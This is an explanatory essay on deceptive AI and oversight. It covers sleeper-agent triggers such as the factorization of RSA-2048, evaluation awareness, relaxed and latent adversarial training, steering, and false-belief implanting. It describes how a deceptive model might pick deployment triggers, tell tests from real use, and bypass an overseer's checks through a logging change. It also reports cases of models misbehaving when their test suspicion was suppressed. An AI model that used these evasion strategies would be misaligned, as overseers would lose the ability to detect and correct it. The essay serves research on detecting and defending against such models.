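*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which Hubinger co-wrote, distinguishes the products of optimisation from things that optimise. A person designs a bottle cap by searching for something that will keep water in a bottle, but the cap doesn't search for anything. A neural network could search, for instance by predicting the outcomes of several plans and choosing the plan whose outcome it rates highest. If a network like that had its own aims and understood that it was in training, it could come up with an RSA check, or look for any other sign that training was over, without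 training having built the check in.

The interviewer asked why a deceptive model would choose a sign that might have only a 0.01% chance of ever appearing in a user's prompt. Hubinger answered that the model can be conservative, since a few chances to act might be enough as long as nobody caught it in training. A model with internet access could also search for news of the factorization instead of waiting for a user to paste it in.

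Whether training produces deceptive models at all is a harder question. Hubinger, who has spent a lot of time on it, describes the evidence as "very weak" but thinks it leans towards deception being reasonably likely. Gao is more pessimistic. When testers find deceptive behaviour and penalise it, the model can learn either to stop deceiving or to avoid getting caught, and both earn the same score. Gao suggests two reasons it might learn to avoid getting caught. The model might influence its own training, or aims that lead to deception might be easier to learn than the intended ones, which are complicated if they reflect human values. He thinks both have a good chance of being true, but he offers arguments rather than measurements.

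Some researchers expected training to remove deception because deception takes extra work that earns no extra reward. Hubinger counts the sleeper-agent experiments against this view, since the deception he and his colleagues planted in their largest models survived safety training. That is evidence about whether training removes existing deception, but much weaker evidence about whether training creates it. Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, expects a naturally deceptive model to need many different cues to recognise deployment, not one or two. The interviewer suggested that safety training might then destroy 80% or 90% of the cues and make the strategy less likely. Hubinger said his results don't rule this out and that an experiment with more complex triggers could go either way.

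The 1% in the worked example is therefore only an illustration. One informed person might put the figure at 20% and another at 0.01%, and no number of clean tests would bring their estimates closer if the tests can't contain the trigger.

### Tests that a model can recognise

A model doesn't need a cryptographic sign of deployment if it can already recognise ordinary tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's internal or stated judgement that somebody is testing it. If a model can tell tests from real use, overseers will struggle to create a situation it takes as real. An overseer can type the words a user would type, but a file system that is too tidy or a temptation that is oddly convenient may reveal the test. Unlike producing the factors of RSA-2048, making a test realistic is a matter of degree, and better test design can help.

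The most direct way to measure whether a model can tell an evaluation from real use is to ask it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed each transcript to a model, asked it up to five closed questions about where the conversation came from, and used the share of answers pointing to an evaluation as a score. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Twelve models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each closed-source family, the newest model did best.

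Li and colleagues report that Needham and colleagues (2025) found values up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts in an earlier benchmark. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model on that benchmark still did worse than a simple human baseline.

Some of this apparent skill comes from how researchers build the test. Li and colleagues found that every judge rated real transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when ideally it would explain none. Their benchmark also measures what a model can work out when asked, and a model that can answer the question may never raise it unprompted. An average like AUROC doesn't show how often a cautious model could be nearly certain that a situation is real, which is what matters if the model is deceptive.

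Researchers can also read what a model writes while it reasons. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about evaluations in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming. They add that Anthropic saw the rate of remarks about evaluations rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that OpenAI's reasoning models often wrote in their reasoning that they recognised an alignment test, and that recognising a test made them less likely to act covertly.

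*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam's responses mention testing in safety tests and in real traffic, using another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, to find the remarks. The rates were similar except on one jailbreak test. The report warns, however, that a model may be aware of a test without saying so. Li and colleagues make the same point about models that don't write out their reasoning. Those models mention testing less than 1% of the time, but they don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of it.

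A model's activations can sometimes show that it suspects a test when its text doesn't mention it. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found internal signs of this suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite. The signs were only internal in 6.5% of turns, only in the text in 0.8%, and in both in 0.3%, while another 9.4% of turns were unclear. Excluding the unclear turns, someone who read only the text would have caught about one case in seven. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports other Anthropic figures, with internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, 16% of a test of destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

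These methods sometimes give conflicting results. Stated evaluation awareness was higher in Claude Opus 4.8 than in other recent models, but Petri, an automated auditing tool, gave the opposite result. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of the model's system card (the developer's published report on its testing), Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong. In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic still called the rates of evaluation awareness significant and said that the model didn't always state its awareness.

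GPT-6 Astra shows why this makes a good result harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test built after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the company's evidence from a honeypot, a test that tempts a model to cheat. The testers hid a second target in the software around a difficult hacking problem. Astra never went for it, but in at least half of the runs it reasoned about how it would be graded. This reasoning makes the zero weaker evidence of how Astra would behave outside a test, though it doesn't prove that Astra would cheat there, because a model with no wish to cheat might reason about grading too. A September update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System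 Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

None of these measurements shows that awareness makes a model behave worse in deployment. To show that, researchers would have to compare the same model on the same task when it believes it is being tested and when it believes the situation is real. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a rough version of this experiment, on a task where a model's own values bias its answers. Telling the model at the start of the prompt that it was in an evaluation made it mention testing more often and greatly reduced the bias. This is good evidence that such a sentence can change behaviour in one task, though the model may have taken it as a hint to be careful. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly, according to a passage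 quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. But Anthropic noted that suspecting a test may also be part of how the model spots misuse in real life. Awareness could also make a model behave worse in tests than in deployment. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it knows that nothing there has consequences.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared real traffic, simulated traffic and traditional tests on GPT-5.2, using three measures of test awareness. On each measure, the rate for simulated traffic was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real traffic, while the rate for traditional tests was much higher. But a simulation of ordinary use can't contain a situation that hasn't come up yet.

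Some suspicion may be unavoidable because it comes from the task itself. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, observes that many of the worst risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to models. A model that suddenly has the chance to sabotage such a task could reasonably suspect a test. The test is still representative if the model would be just as suspicious of the real task in deployment, but not if the real situation also contains something that convinces the model it is real.

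### No trial run

Gao himself raises the objection that an overseer could wait for the difficult inputs to appear and deal with them then. Suppose the overseer checks every action an agent proposes by simulating its consequences. Until somebody factors RSA-2048, no simulation can contain the factors. Once they are public, the overseer can put them into every simulation and catch a model that simply starts misbehaving when it sees them.

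Gao replies that the damage may begin earlier. In one hypothetical case, an agent proposes a change to some logging software in March that also lets it bypass the overseer's checks. The simulations look harmless because the simulated agent never sees the factors. When the factors are published in June, the agent starts to misbehave, and the check that would have caught it no longer runs.

Gao considered a test for this in which the overseer simulates the proposed change, then replaces the agent with a dummy that attacks when it sees a phrase anyone can type, such as "chariots chariots". If the checks still stop the dummy, the change hasn't broken them. But the agent might instead propose a complicated machine that nobody understands and that operates outside the checks. The overseer can simulate the machine, but not what it does after the factors appear. Rejecting every action with side effects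 that nobody understands would leave the agent unable to do much. Gao at first thought that even an AI with no such intention could easily take such actions by accident. He later withdrew the claim, because choosing them reliably seems to require some model of their effects.

Waiting is even worse when the first failure could let a model escape human control, because nobody could then adjust the training and try again. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He divides inputs into safe ones, which overseers can use for training and testing, and dangerous ones, on which a model has a real chance to escape. Good behaviour on the safe inputs has to carry over to the dangerous ones, but overseers can't check this directly because a genuine test would itself be dangerous.

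Success the first time is real evidence that the method works, but each new set of dangerous inputs is another first attempt. There are also fewer safe inputs as models improve. A model that is very good at manipulating people may be dangerous to talk to at all, and one that is very good at hacking may be dangerous to run on most computers.

Carlsmith doesn't think this makes confidence impossible. He is quite sure that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance. Engineers also landed people on the moon without a chance to fail first. And a model doesn't have to be safe on every dangerous input, only on those it will receive. He also points out that researchers can test an AI far more thoroughly than a person, and thinks it may not be very hard to come to trust a roughly human-level AI with such an opportunity more than one would trust a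 human.

The comparison with Bob works because Carlsmith knows a lot about people and has no reason to think that Bob spent years acting as a friend to get that chance. With a deceptive model, the overseer has to worry about that. Carlsmith considers ruling it out the hardest part of making an AI's motives safe. If training accidentally rewards a model for cheating on tasks, the model might still refuse to seize power. A model that deliberately misleads its overseers about what it will do leaves much less room for error. Behavioural tests alone may not expose such a model, so Carlsmith wants to combine them with tools that make a model's reasoning and internal workings easier to see.

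## Describing an input instead of producing it

Ordinary adversarial training requires the adversary to produce a text on which the model misbehaves. To get around the RSA-2048 problem, Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary can instead describe a class of texts. An example is "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048", which anyone can write without factoring the number. Christiano calls such a description a pseudo-input. The model can't be run on a description, so an overseer judges how it would behave on an input that fitted the description, and training penalises the model based on that judgement. Hubinger worked out a formal version in 2019, with Christiano's guidance, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*.

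The scheme aims only at acceptable behaviour, a lower standard than good performance. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is failing to do anything useful. For example, a model could give a wrong answer to a tax question and still meet the standard, but not if it planned to disable the overseer's checks. Following Christiano, Hubinger wants the standard to be strict enough that people could be happy with any model that always met it and also did well on average, but loose enough that always meeting it doesn't make a hard task much harder.

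### The procedure

Hubinger's version repeats four steps during training:

1. The adversary examines the model M and proposes a description α on which M seems likely to behave unacceptably.
2. The overseer estimates P(α), the probability that an input fitting α will turn up in deployment.
3. The overseer estimates P(bad | α, M), the probability that M behaves unacceptably if such an input does turn up.
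4. The training algorithm adds the product of the two estimates to M's penalty and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

Suppose the adversary reads the weights of Christiano's model, finds the stored 617-digit number and the branch that depends on it, and proposes "the input contains two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048". The overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that the factors will reach the model before it is retired. After tracing the branch through the weights, the overseer puts the probability of bad behaviour at 95%, allowing a 5% chance of having misread the circuit. The penalty is 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285. In the model's twin without the switch, the overseer finds nothing that responds to the factors and puts the probability at 1%, for a penalty of 0.003. The two models had identical scores on ordinary tests, but the first model's penalty is 95 times larger, so training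 now favours the safe one.

The last step is difficult because gradient descent requires information about how the penalty changes with each weight, and an overseer's judgement doesn't supply that. One crude solution is to have the overseer score many slightly altered copies of the model and to move the weights towards the copies with lower penalties. For a large model, that would take a great deal of computation and overseer time.

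In Hubinger's main formula, P(α) is the probability that a single deployment input fits α. If one input in a billion contains the factors, the penalty for the model with the switch is about 10⁻⁹, too small to influence training, even though a single failure might be a catastrophe. In a footnote, he gives a variant that uses the probability that at least one input in the whole deployment fits α. The 30% in the example is a probability of this second kind.

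If the estimates are right, the product is the probability that an input both fits α and leads to bad behaviour. It can't exceed the total probability of bad behaviour, but it can be much lower. If a model has ten independent triggers, each with a 1% chance of appearing, the total risk is about 9.6%, while a description of any one trigger gives a product of at most 1%. The adversary would do better to describe all ten, as "an input that contains any of these".

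### Which descriptions to allow

Christiano sets two requirements for pseudo-inputs. It must still be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on all of them. And if the model behaves unacceptably on any, the adversary must be able to find one such pseudo-input easily.

Meeting one of these requirements makes the other harder to meet. If the adversary may propose only concrete texts, a model can easily behave well on all of them, but the adversary can't find the RSA-2048 trigger. An adversary that may propose anything can always win with "an input that would make this model want to do harm". The model does harm on such inputs by definition, so no training could teach it to behave well on them. Christiano therefore allows "an input that contains X" and bans descriptions that mention the model's bad response. A model can receive the factors of RSA-2048 and still behave well, so penalizing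 misbehavior on them can train it to do so.

Hubinger thinks this ban might be awkward to enforce if the adversary can otherwise use very general descriptions. A yes-or-no rule also treats all permitted descriptions alike, even though an overseer should worry most about inputs that are likely to turn up. Instead of a ban, he weights the penalty by P(α), the probability that an input matching the description α turns up in deployment. The adversary may now propose "an input that would make this model do harm". P(bad | α, M) is then 1, so the penalty equals P(α). If the overseer estimates P(α) at 0.1% for a safe model, the penalty is 0.001, which is small enough to be fair.

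But a description like this doesn't help the overseer, because estimating its probability means estimating how likely the model is to do harm, which was the original problem. Hubinger accepts this and notes that the overseer has to discover any relevant information the description leaves out. He still sees reason to keep the adversary, because limiting it to specific descriptions gives the overseer something definite to check, and because developers can train the adversary by rewarding it for descriptions that raise the overseer's estimate of bad behaviour.

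The weight also makes the penalty depend on a forecast. If an overseer gave the factors a 0.1% chance of arriving instead of 30%, the penalty for the model with the switch would be 0.00095. A disagreement about quantum computers would therefore make the pressure to remove the switch 300 times weaker. Christiano's ban requires no such forecast, which is an advantage when nobody knows how likely an input is.

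### Judging behaviour that nobody can sample

The hardest step is estimating P(bad | α, M). If the description is an ordinary one, such as "the input is a poem", the overseer can run the model on a thousand poems and count the failures. Nobody can produce an input containing the factors of RSA-2048, so the overseer has to estimate that probability by reasoning about the model.

Hubinger is hopeful partly because the overseer has to predict only whether the model would behave unacceptably, not everything about a world in which somebody has factored RSA-2048. The overseer also needs to know only the conditions that the model itself can recognise, since conditions the model can't test don't matter. Hubinger expects the overseer to know these because he builds it out of the model, a construction he calls amplification. In the version he mostly has in mind, the overseer is a person who answers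 questions with the model's help, and the same arrangement plays the adversary. Together, the person and the model should have all the information that the model has alone.

This works for Christiano's model because someone who finds the stored number and sees what it controls can predict the bad behaviour without knowing the factors.

The argument is weaker than it appears, because a network can use information it can't report. People recognise a friend's face without being able to say how. A model could likewise contain a working check for the factors but give no useful answer when asked what would make it misbehave. A deceptive model would also have a reason to give a false answer. Hubinger concludes that the amplified model must know more about M than M does, and he concedes that this is hard to achieve.

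A commenter under his post objected that proposing a trigger is usually much harder than recognising one on arrival, so a model might not be able to predict which inputs would make it misbehave. A model that plans to wait for the factors has already chosen its trigger, and the adversary only has to find the plan. But Hubinger also considers models that behave well only because they haven't yet learned or thought enough. Such a model might become deceptive after reading some future news story or reasoning for a long time. Its weights need not contain a trigger as a stored number or rule, so giving the overseer everything the model currently knows might not reveal one. Hubinger's argument is therefore fairly strong for a fixed switch like Christiano's but much weaker for deception that would develop only later.

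### An overseer made from the model it judges

If M is deceptive, an overseer built from M may be deceptive too. Hubinger calls this the recursion problem. He distinguishes it from the oversight problem of how even a trustworthy overseer could correct an untrustworthy model.

His answer to the recursion problem relies partly on keeping people involved, at least early in training. The procedure also only has to work on the models that training actually passes through, not every possible model. An overseer made from an older, trusted copy may be enough if newer copies can't yet deceive it. Suppose a model needs at least 1,024 training steps before it could fool an overseer made from the copy at step 0. At step 1,023, that overseer examines the saved copies. It starts near the middle, then moves to earlier copies if it finds unacceptable behaviour and to later ones if it doesn't. This finds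 the first bad copy in about ten checks instead of 1,023. The developers then go back to the copy just before it and change the training.

This search assumes that the bad behaviour persists once it appears. More seriously, somebody has to know the figure of 1,024. If a model could fool the overseer after 500 steps, the search might find nothing wrong. The first copy also has to be trustworthy, which is plausible for a model near the start of training that can't yet plan anything.

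For the oversight problem, Hubinger gives four conditions for success. Here ε is the largest probability of unacceptable behaviour in deployment that people are prepared to tolerate, for example 0.1%:

1. Whenever the overseer puts a model's risk below ε, the true risk is below ε.
2. For every model with a risk above ε, there is some description that would convince the overseer of this.
3. The adversary can find such a description without too much difficulty.
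4. Training can find, without too much difficulty, a model that the overseer confidently puts below ε.

To avoid underestimating the risk, the overseer needs to understand deployment well. Hubinger notes a danger in this: the overseer is an amplified M, so making it better at telling deployment from training may also make M better at choosing when to misbehave. The overseer can still be quite unsure how likely most descriptions are, as long as its uncertainty doesn't keep every model's estimated risk above ε.

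Catching dangerous models is easier than it sounds, because Hubinger's overseer distrusts any model it doesn't yet understand. Suppose the overseer assigns a 5% risk to any model it can't read, and someone scrambles the check for RSA-2048 and scatters it through millions of weights, as a commenter under *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* suggested. The adversary no longer has to find the check. It can propose any failure that the readable parts of the network don't rule out, such as "an input containing the answer to some unsolved puzzle", and the overseer keeps its estimate at 5%, so the model fails.

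The overseer's estimate also stays at 5% for a perfectly safe model it can't read, and that model fails too, so distrust alone is not enough. Training has to produce a model that is safe, capable and readable enough for the estimate to fall below 0.1%. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition. A safe model should at least help make itself readable, but it might not succeed. Readable models might also be less capable than others, which would give developers a commercial reason to skip the procedure.

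Descriptions that no input satisfies are less of a problem, because the overseer can still use the price of Hubinger's refundable contract before anyone knows whether a matching input exists.

### What the scheme leaves unsolved

Hubinger acknowledges that the procedure includes no method for reading a model. He presents his analysis partly as a way to find out which interpretability tools overseers would need. In his sketch of a solution, designers would build the network with separate parts for its picture of the world, its planning and its aims. They would check that each part did only its own job, and reward the model during training for staying easy to inspect. An overseer could then judge the aims directly.

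Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was somewhat sceptical of this sketch. He guessed that many kinds of intelligent system don't divide neatly into a picture of the world, a search and an objective. He was happy for people to study systems that do, but worried about a plan that relied on the division. Others in the discussion pointed out that the division is a minor part of Hubinger's argument, and Shah said he couldn't clearly explain what bothered him about it.

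Shah's doubts about worst-case guarantees in general are a stronger objection. He set them out in comments on an earlier post of Christiano's, first published in February 2018, which listed adversarial training, mathematical verification and interpretability as ways to prevent catastrophic failures. Shah wrote that an adversary has to find every way a model could fail, because the model could still fail in any way the adversary missed. He thought an adversary with enough extra information might do this, but that it would be very hard to know whether it had. He thought interpretability tools would add safety without giving a guarantee, because nobody could be sure that the tools showed every possible failure in a form people understood. Verification needs a precise statement of what the model must never do, and Shah doubted that anyone could write one. He still wanted more research on all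 three.

An adversary can describe failures that it can't demonstrate, and one description can cover an enormous number of inputs. But we still can't tell when the adversary has finished. Hubinger's distrustful overseer has the same problem, even though it puts the burden of proof on the model. When the overseer declares itself satisfied, it may have understood everything it looked at and still have missed something.

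Training against the overseer's judgement may teach the model to become harder to read, just as Gao argued that penalties for deception may teach a model to avoid getting caught. When a commenter objected that this might train the model to deceive, Hubinger agreed that it was one of the main concerns, but replied that the overseer only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. At that stage the model isn't deliberately trying to trick the overseer, and the danger is ordinary overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training signal instead of what the signal was meant to measure. He hoped to deal with that by enforcing some easily checked property that rules out deception, such as caring only about the immediate step. His answer is reasonable if overseers watch the model from the start, but it doesn't help with a model that is already deceptive when they begin.

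As a partial defence, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that developers keep the techniques they use for the final safety check separate from those they use in training. If the overseer's interpretability tools shape the penalty, developers should use a different set to decide whether to release the model. Hubinger's scheme would then require two sets of tools good enough to interpret the model, when even one would be a major advance.

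### Has anyone tried it?

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no implementation of the full scheme, in which an overseer judges behaviour on inputs that nobody can produce and training uses that judgement. The Google DeepMind paper discusses Christiano's factoring example but suggests that the adversary generate internal activations instead of descriptions, building on research such as *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024). A version of Christiano's ban applies here too, since the adversary must not create activations that amount to a belief that the developer wants the bad action.

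The closest experiment with descriptions is in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which searched for categories of ordinary questions that lead a model to break a principle such as "The assistant should not be sexist." A category is a short description in plain English, for instance that the query is in Chinese and asks about family roles. One language model proposes categories, and a second writes realistic queries that fit them. The target model answers the queries, and a scoring model rates how badly each answer breaks the principle. The category's score is the average of these ratings.

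Rahn and colleagues tried two ways of searching. One uses reinforcement learning to train the category writer to propose higher-scoring categories. The other keeps a pool of the queries that drew the worst answers so far, asks a strong language model what they have in common, and tests variations on its answer. They ran both on seven models, with twelve principles drawn from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. With the same number of queries, both methods found categories that drew worse answers than the categories found by random sampling. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often predicted that AI would rule humanity when the query asked in Chinese for a timeline of the distant future. GPT-4.1-Mini recommended illegal weapons when asked about useful items for surviving in prison.

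Rahn and colleagues' reasoning about risk resembles Hubinger's product. They point out that a category matters if it often causes violations and makes up even a small share of real traffic, or if it rarely causes them but makes up a large share. Their score measures only the behaviour, but frequency enters indirectly because they trained the category writer and the query writer on real user queries. They only find the failures, though they hope developers will aim new training data at the categories.

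The results are good evidence that searching through descriptions can find failures that fixed sets of test questions miss, which lends some support to Christiano's requirement that the adversary's job be easy. They provide no evidence on whether an overseer can judge behaviour without sampling it, because every score comes from running the target model on real text. Given the category "the query contains the factors of RSA-2048", the query writer would have to make up two long numbers, which would almost certainly be wrong. Christiano's model would reject them and answer politely, so the category would get a low score.

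## Changing a model's internal state in place of its input

An overseer who can't supply the factors of RSA-2048 can still edit the activation that indicates whether a model's input contains them. Suppose this activation is a single unit, g, which is 0 on every ordinary input and would be 1 on an input containing the factors. The overseer runs the model on an ordinary prompt, sets g to 1 partway through the computation, and lets the remaining layers finish.

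In a toy network, a detector for the factors of RSA-2048 outputs a number g, and the later layers score three possible responses and give the one with the highest score. Helping with the request always scores 2, remarking that somebody has factored RSA-2048 scores 3g, and attacking scores 5g in one model and 0 in another. When g is 0, both models help. When the overseer sets g to 1, the first model's scores for helping, remarking and attacking are 2, 3 and 5, so it attacks. The second model's scores are 2, 3 and 0, so it only makes the remark. No prompt that anyone can type today would distinguish the two models. Finding the detector would not distinguish them either, because both contain it, so the overseer has to see how the rest of the network uses g.

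Christiano suggested in 2018 that an adversary might control some of a model's internal computation instead of only its inputs. He added that the adversary should be able to produce any failure that could arise naturally, but that its control needs limits because an adversary with too much power can trivially cause a catastrophe. In the toy network, such an adversary could ignore g and add 4 to the attack score, which would make both models attack, including the harmless one.

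A commenter under Gao's post proposed a similar adversary, assuming that a safe model would have to be changed more than a deceptive one before it behaved badly. The commenter also warned that this could fail, because a safe model may contain a useful circuit that predicts what a hostile opponent would do, and an adversary that can edit the network might use that circuit to produce bad actions.

### Training against edited activations

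Latent adversarial training lets an adversary edit a model's activations and then trains the model to behave well despite the edits. Split the model into a lower part f, which turns a prompt x into activations, and an upper part u, which turns those activations into a response. The adversary adds a vector δ to the activations. In the version that Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed, each prompt comes with a good response y and a bad response ỹ. The adversary looks for the δ that makes the bad response most likely:

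minimise L(u(f(x) + δ), ỹ) over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here L is a loss that is small when the model is likely to give the stated response, and ε limits the length of δ. Training then adjusts the weights to make the good response likely while δ is in place:

minimise L(u(f(x) + δ), y) over the weights.

The limit ε keeps the adversary from becoming too powerful. In the toy network, the first model attacks once g exceeds 0.4, because 5 × 0.4 = 2. The second model attacks only if the adversary raises the attack score itself by more than 2. Any limit between about 0.4 and 2 therefore lets the adversary make the dangerous model attack but not the safe one. Real networks don't have such a convenient gap, and Sheshadri and colleagues chose their limits by trying several values. For a trigger that nobody can produce, the limit should be at least as large as the change the real input would cause, but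 nobody can measure that change.

The edits apply to the residual stream, a set of numbers that each layer of a language model takes as input and adds to. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results from editing several layers than from editing one, and settled on four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit on the size of the edit. They edited only the positions holding the prompt, not the response.

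Their most relevant experiment used five language models with backdoors that other researchers had planted. A keyword in the prompt made each model comply with harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues acted as if they didn't know the keywords and trained the models to prefer harmless responses, using a standard method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). They did this with and without latent attacks, then tested the results with the real keywords. A separate network scored the responses, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the average scores for three of the models when the keyword was present:

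| Keyword | Before training | DPO alone | DPO with latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |

In a fourth model, DPO alone made the backdoor stronger. Adding latent attacks to DPO lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point.

This is encouraging, because the training greatly weakened backdoors whose triggers it never used. But Sheshadri and colleagues overstate the result when they suggest that their method solves the problem of sleeper agents. They tested keyword backdoors, not the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues built, and every model had fewer than 10 billion parameters. They also knew roughly what kind of harm to look for and trained against examples of it, but an overseer may have no idea what a model would do on seeing the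 factors of RSA-2048.

Knowing which harm to target does seem to matter. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues also tried an adversary that only pushed the model away from good responses, without aiming at a particular bad one. Training against this adversary worked about as well as training against the targeted one for some jailbreaks, but much worse for others. Even models trained against the targeted adversary could still be jailbroken. One of them, based on Meta's Llama 3 8B, complied with a question about Molotov cocktails posed as part of a school history lesson.

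It is also unclear whether the training removes the harmful mechanism or only makes it harder to activate. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained them on two examples of it. This closed 74.7% of the gap between the models trained to forget and the originals, or 59.9% when that training had included latent attacks. Much of the knowledge was evidently still there in both cases. They conclude that their results support but don't confirm the idea that latent attacks help remove the circuits responsible.

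### Steering a model away from suspecting a test

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. The overseer finds a vector v that represents some concept and replaces the activations h with h + cv. A positive c strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it.

If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, suppressing that suspicion should show how it would otherwise behave. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an attempt to do this. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* explains that internal representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training. These representations were active on a set of emails designed to trick the model into blackmail. When researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved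 more.

In one scenario, an automated auditor asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train a content filter and gave it real user data marked "Do Not Use". A competition between models gave it a reason to cheat. Normally, the model did not use the data and explained why. With its representation of fake or suspicious content suppressed, it used the data and wrote that it was explicitly violating the policy. In another scenario, the model managed a mine whose toxic runoff was poisoning nearby villages. Normally, it recognised the scenario as a test and refused to take part. With the same representation suppressed, it kept production going and described the harm to villagers as a manageable trade-off.

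Two transcripts are weak evidence, because a model can respond differently each time. A large enough push in any direction may also disrupt a network, so researchers need to compare steering with a control, such as a random vector of the same length. Anthropic ran its audits under various steering and control settings. Settings that produced fewer remarks about testing generally also produced more concerning behaviour, though the trend was noisy. None of the settings made Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

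The trend has more than one possible explanation. A model's internal suspicion that it is being tested might both prompt the remarks and restrain the misbehaviour, or writing the remarks might restrain the model. Neither explanation requires a plan to deceive anyone, since, as Anthropic points out, noticing a test could simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

Anthropic also checked whether these representations affect behaviour when nobody edits them. Its researchers sampled ten responses from an earlier version of the model to each of 100 honeypot prompts. Among the responses that didn't mention testing, they compared the activations behind good and bad behaviour. The representations predicted whether the behaviour was good or bad slightly better than chance, but left most of the variation unexplained. So suppressing a representation can change behaviour even though its natural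 variation explains little of what the model does.

The effects look modest in later models, as they did when Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

Even perfect steering of this kind would fail to expose Christiano's model. Suppose the toy network has a second unit, t, that is 1 when the network classifies its input as a likely test. If the model misbehaves whenever t is 0, setting t to 0 exposes it. But Christiano's model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors, whatever the value of t, so an overseer who sets t to 0 and leaves g at 0 will still see it help. Suppressing t therefore does not test for models that misbehave only after a specific signal.

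### Giving a model a false belief

An overseer could instead try to convince the model that the signal has arrived. Synthetic document fine-tuning does this by training a model on many invented articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat a false claim as true. To convince a model that RSA-2048 has been factored, the overseer could generate thousands of news stories and technical discussions about the factorization and train the model on them. The prompt would then not need to include a forged news story, which the model might doubt.

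Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models hold such beliefs. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The facts ranged from plausible events after the model's training data ended to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. They compared these models with the unedited model, a model with a persuasive system prompt, and a model edited with AlphaEdit, a method for changing individual facts by editing the weights.

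They looked for three signs of belief: whether a model used the fact in related tasks, whether it kept using the fact when challenged, and whether its activations resembled those for facts it had learned normally. Models given a persuasive prompt used the false fact in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. AlphaEdit worked badly throughout. Models trained on documents kept most of their false beliefs, even when told that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. Letting another model, Qwen3-32B, reason at greater length made little difference.

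Slocum and colleagues examined the activations with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones along a single direction. In their hardest test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained the probes specifically to detect the false ones. The probes detected most of them but missed every false event from after the training cut-off and three of the five from before it.

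A factorization of RSA-2048 would be a post-cutoff event, so this seems promising for the overseer. But post-cutoff events are the easiest case, because the model has nothing to unlearn. The unedited model already found many of the false versions plausible. The synthetic documents may also leave traces. They contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and one of the probes Slocum and colleagues examined relied partly on how normal a statement seemed. Slocum and colleagues worry that a sufficiently intelligent model that knew about the technique could use such differences to infer that a belief was false.

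A model can also act on a belief in one setting and reject it in another. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that language models have collections of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs, and that the main problem is measurement. An overseer needs to know whether the model acts on the news when it has a chance to do harm, and quiz questions about the news may not reveal that.

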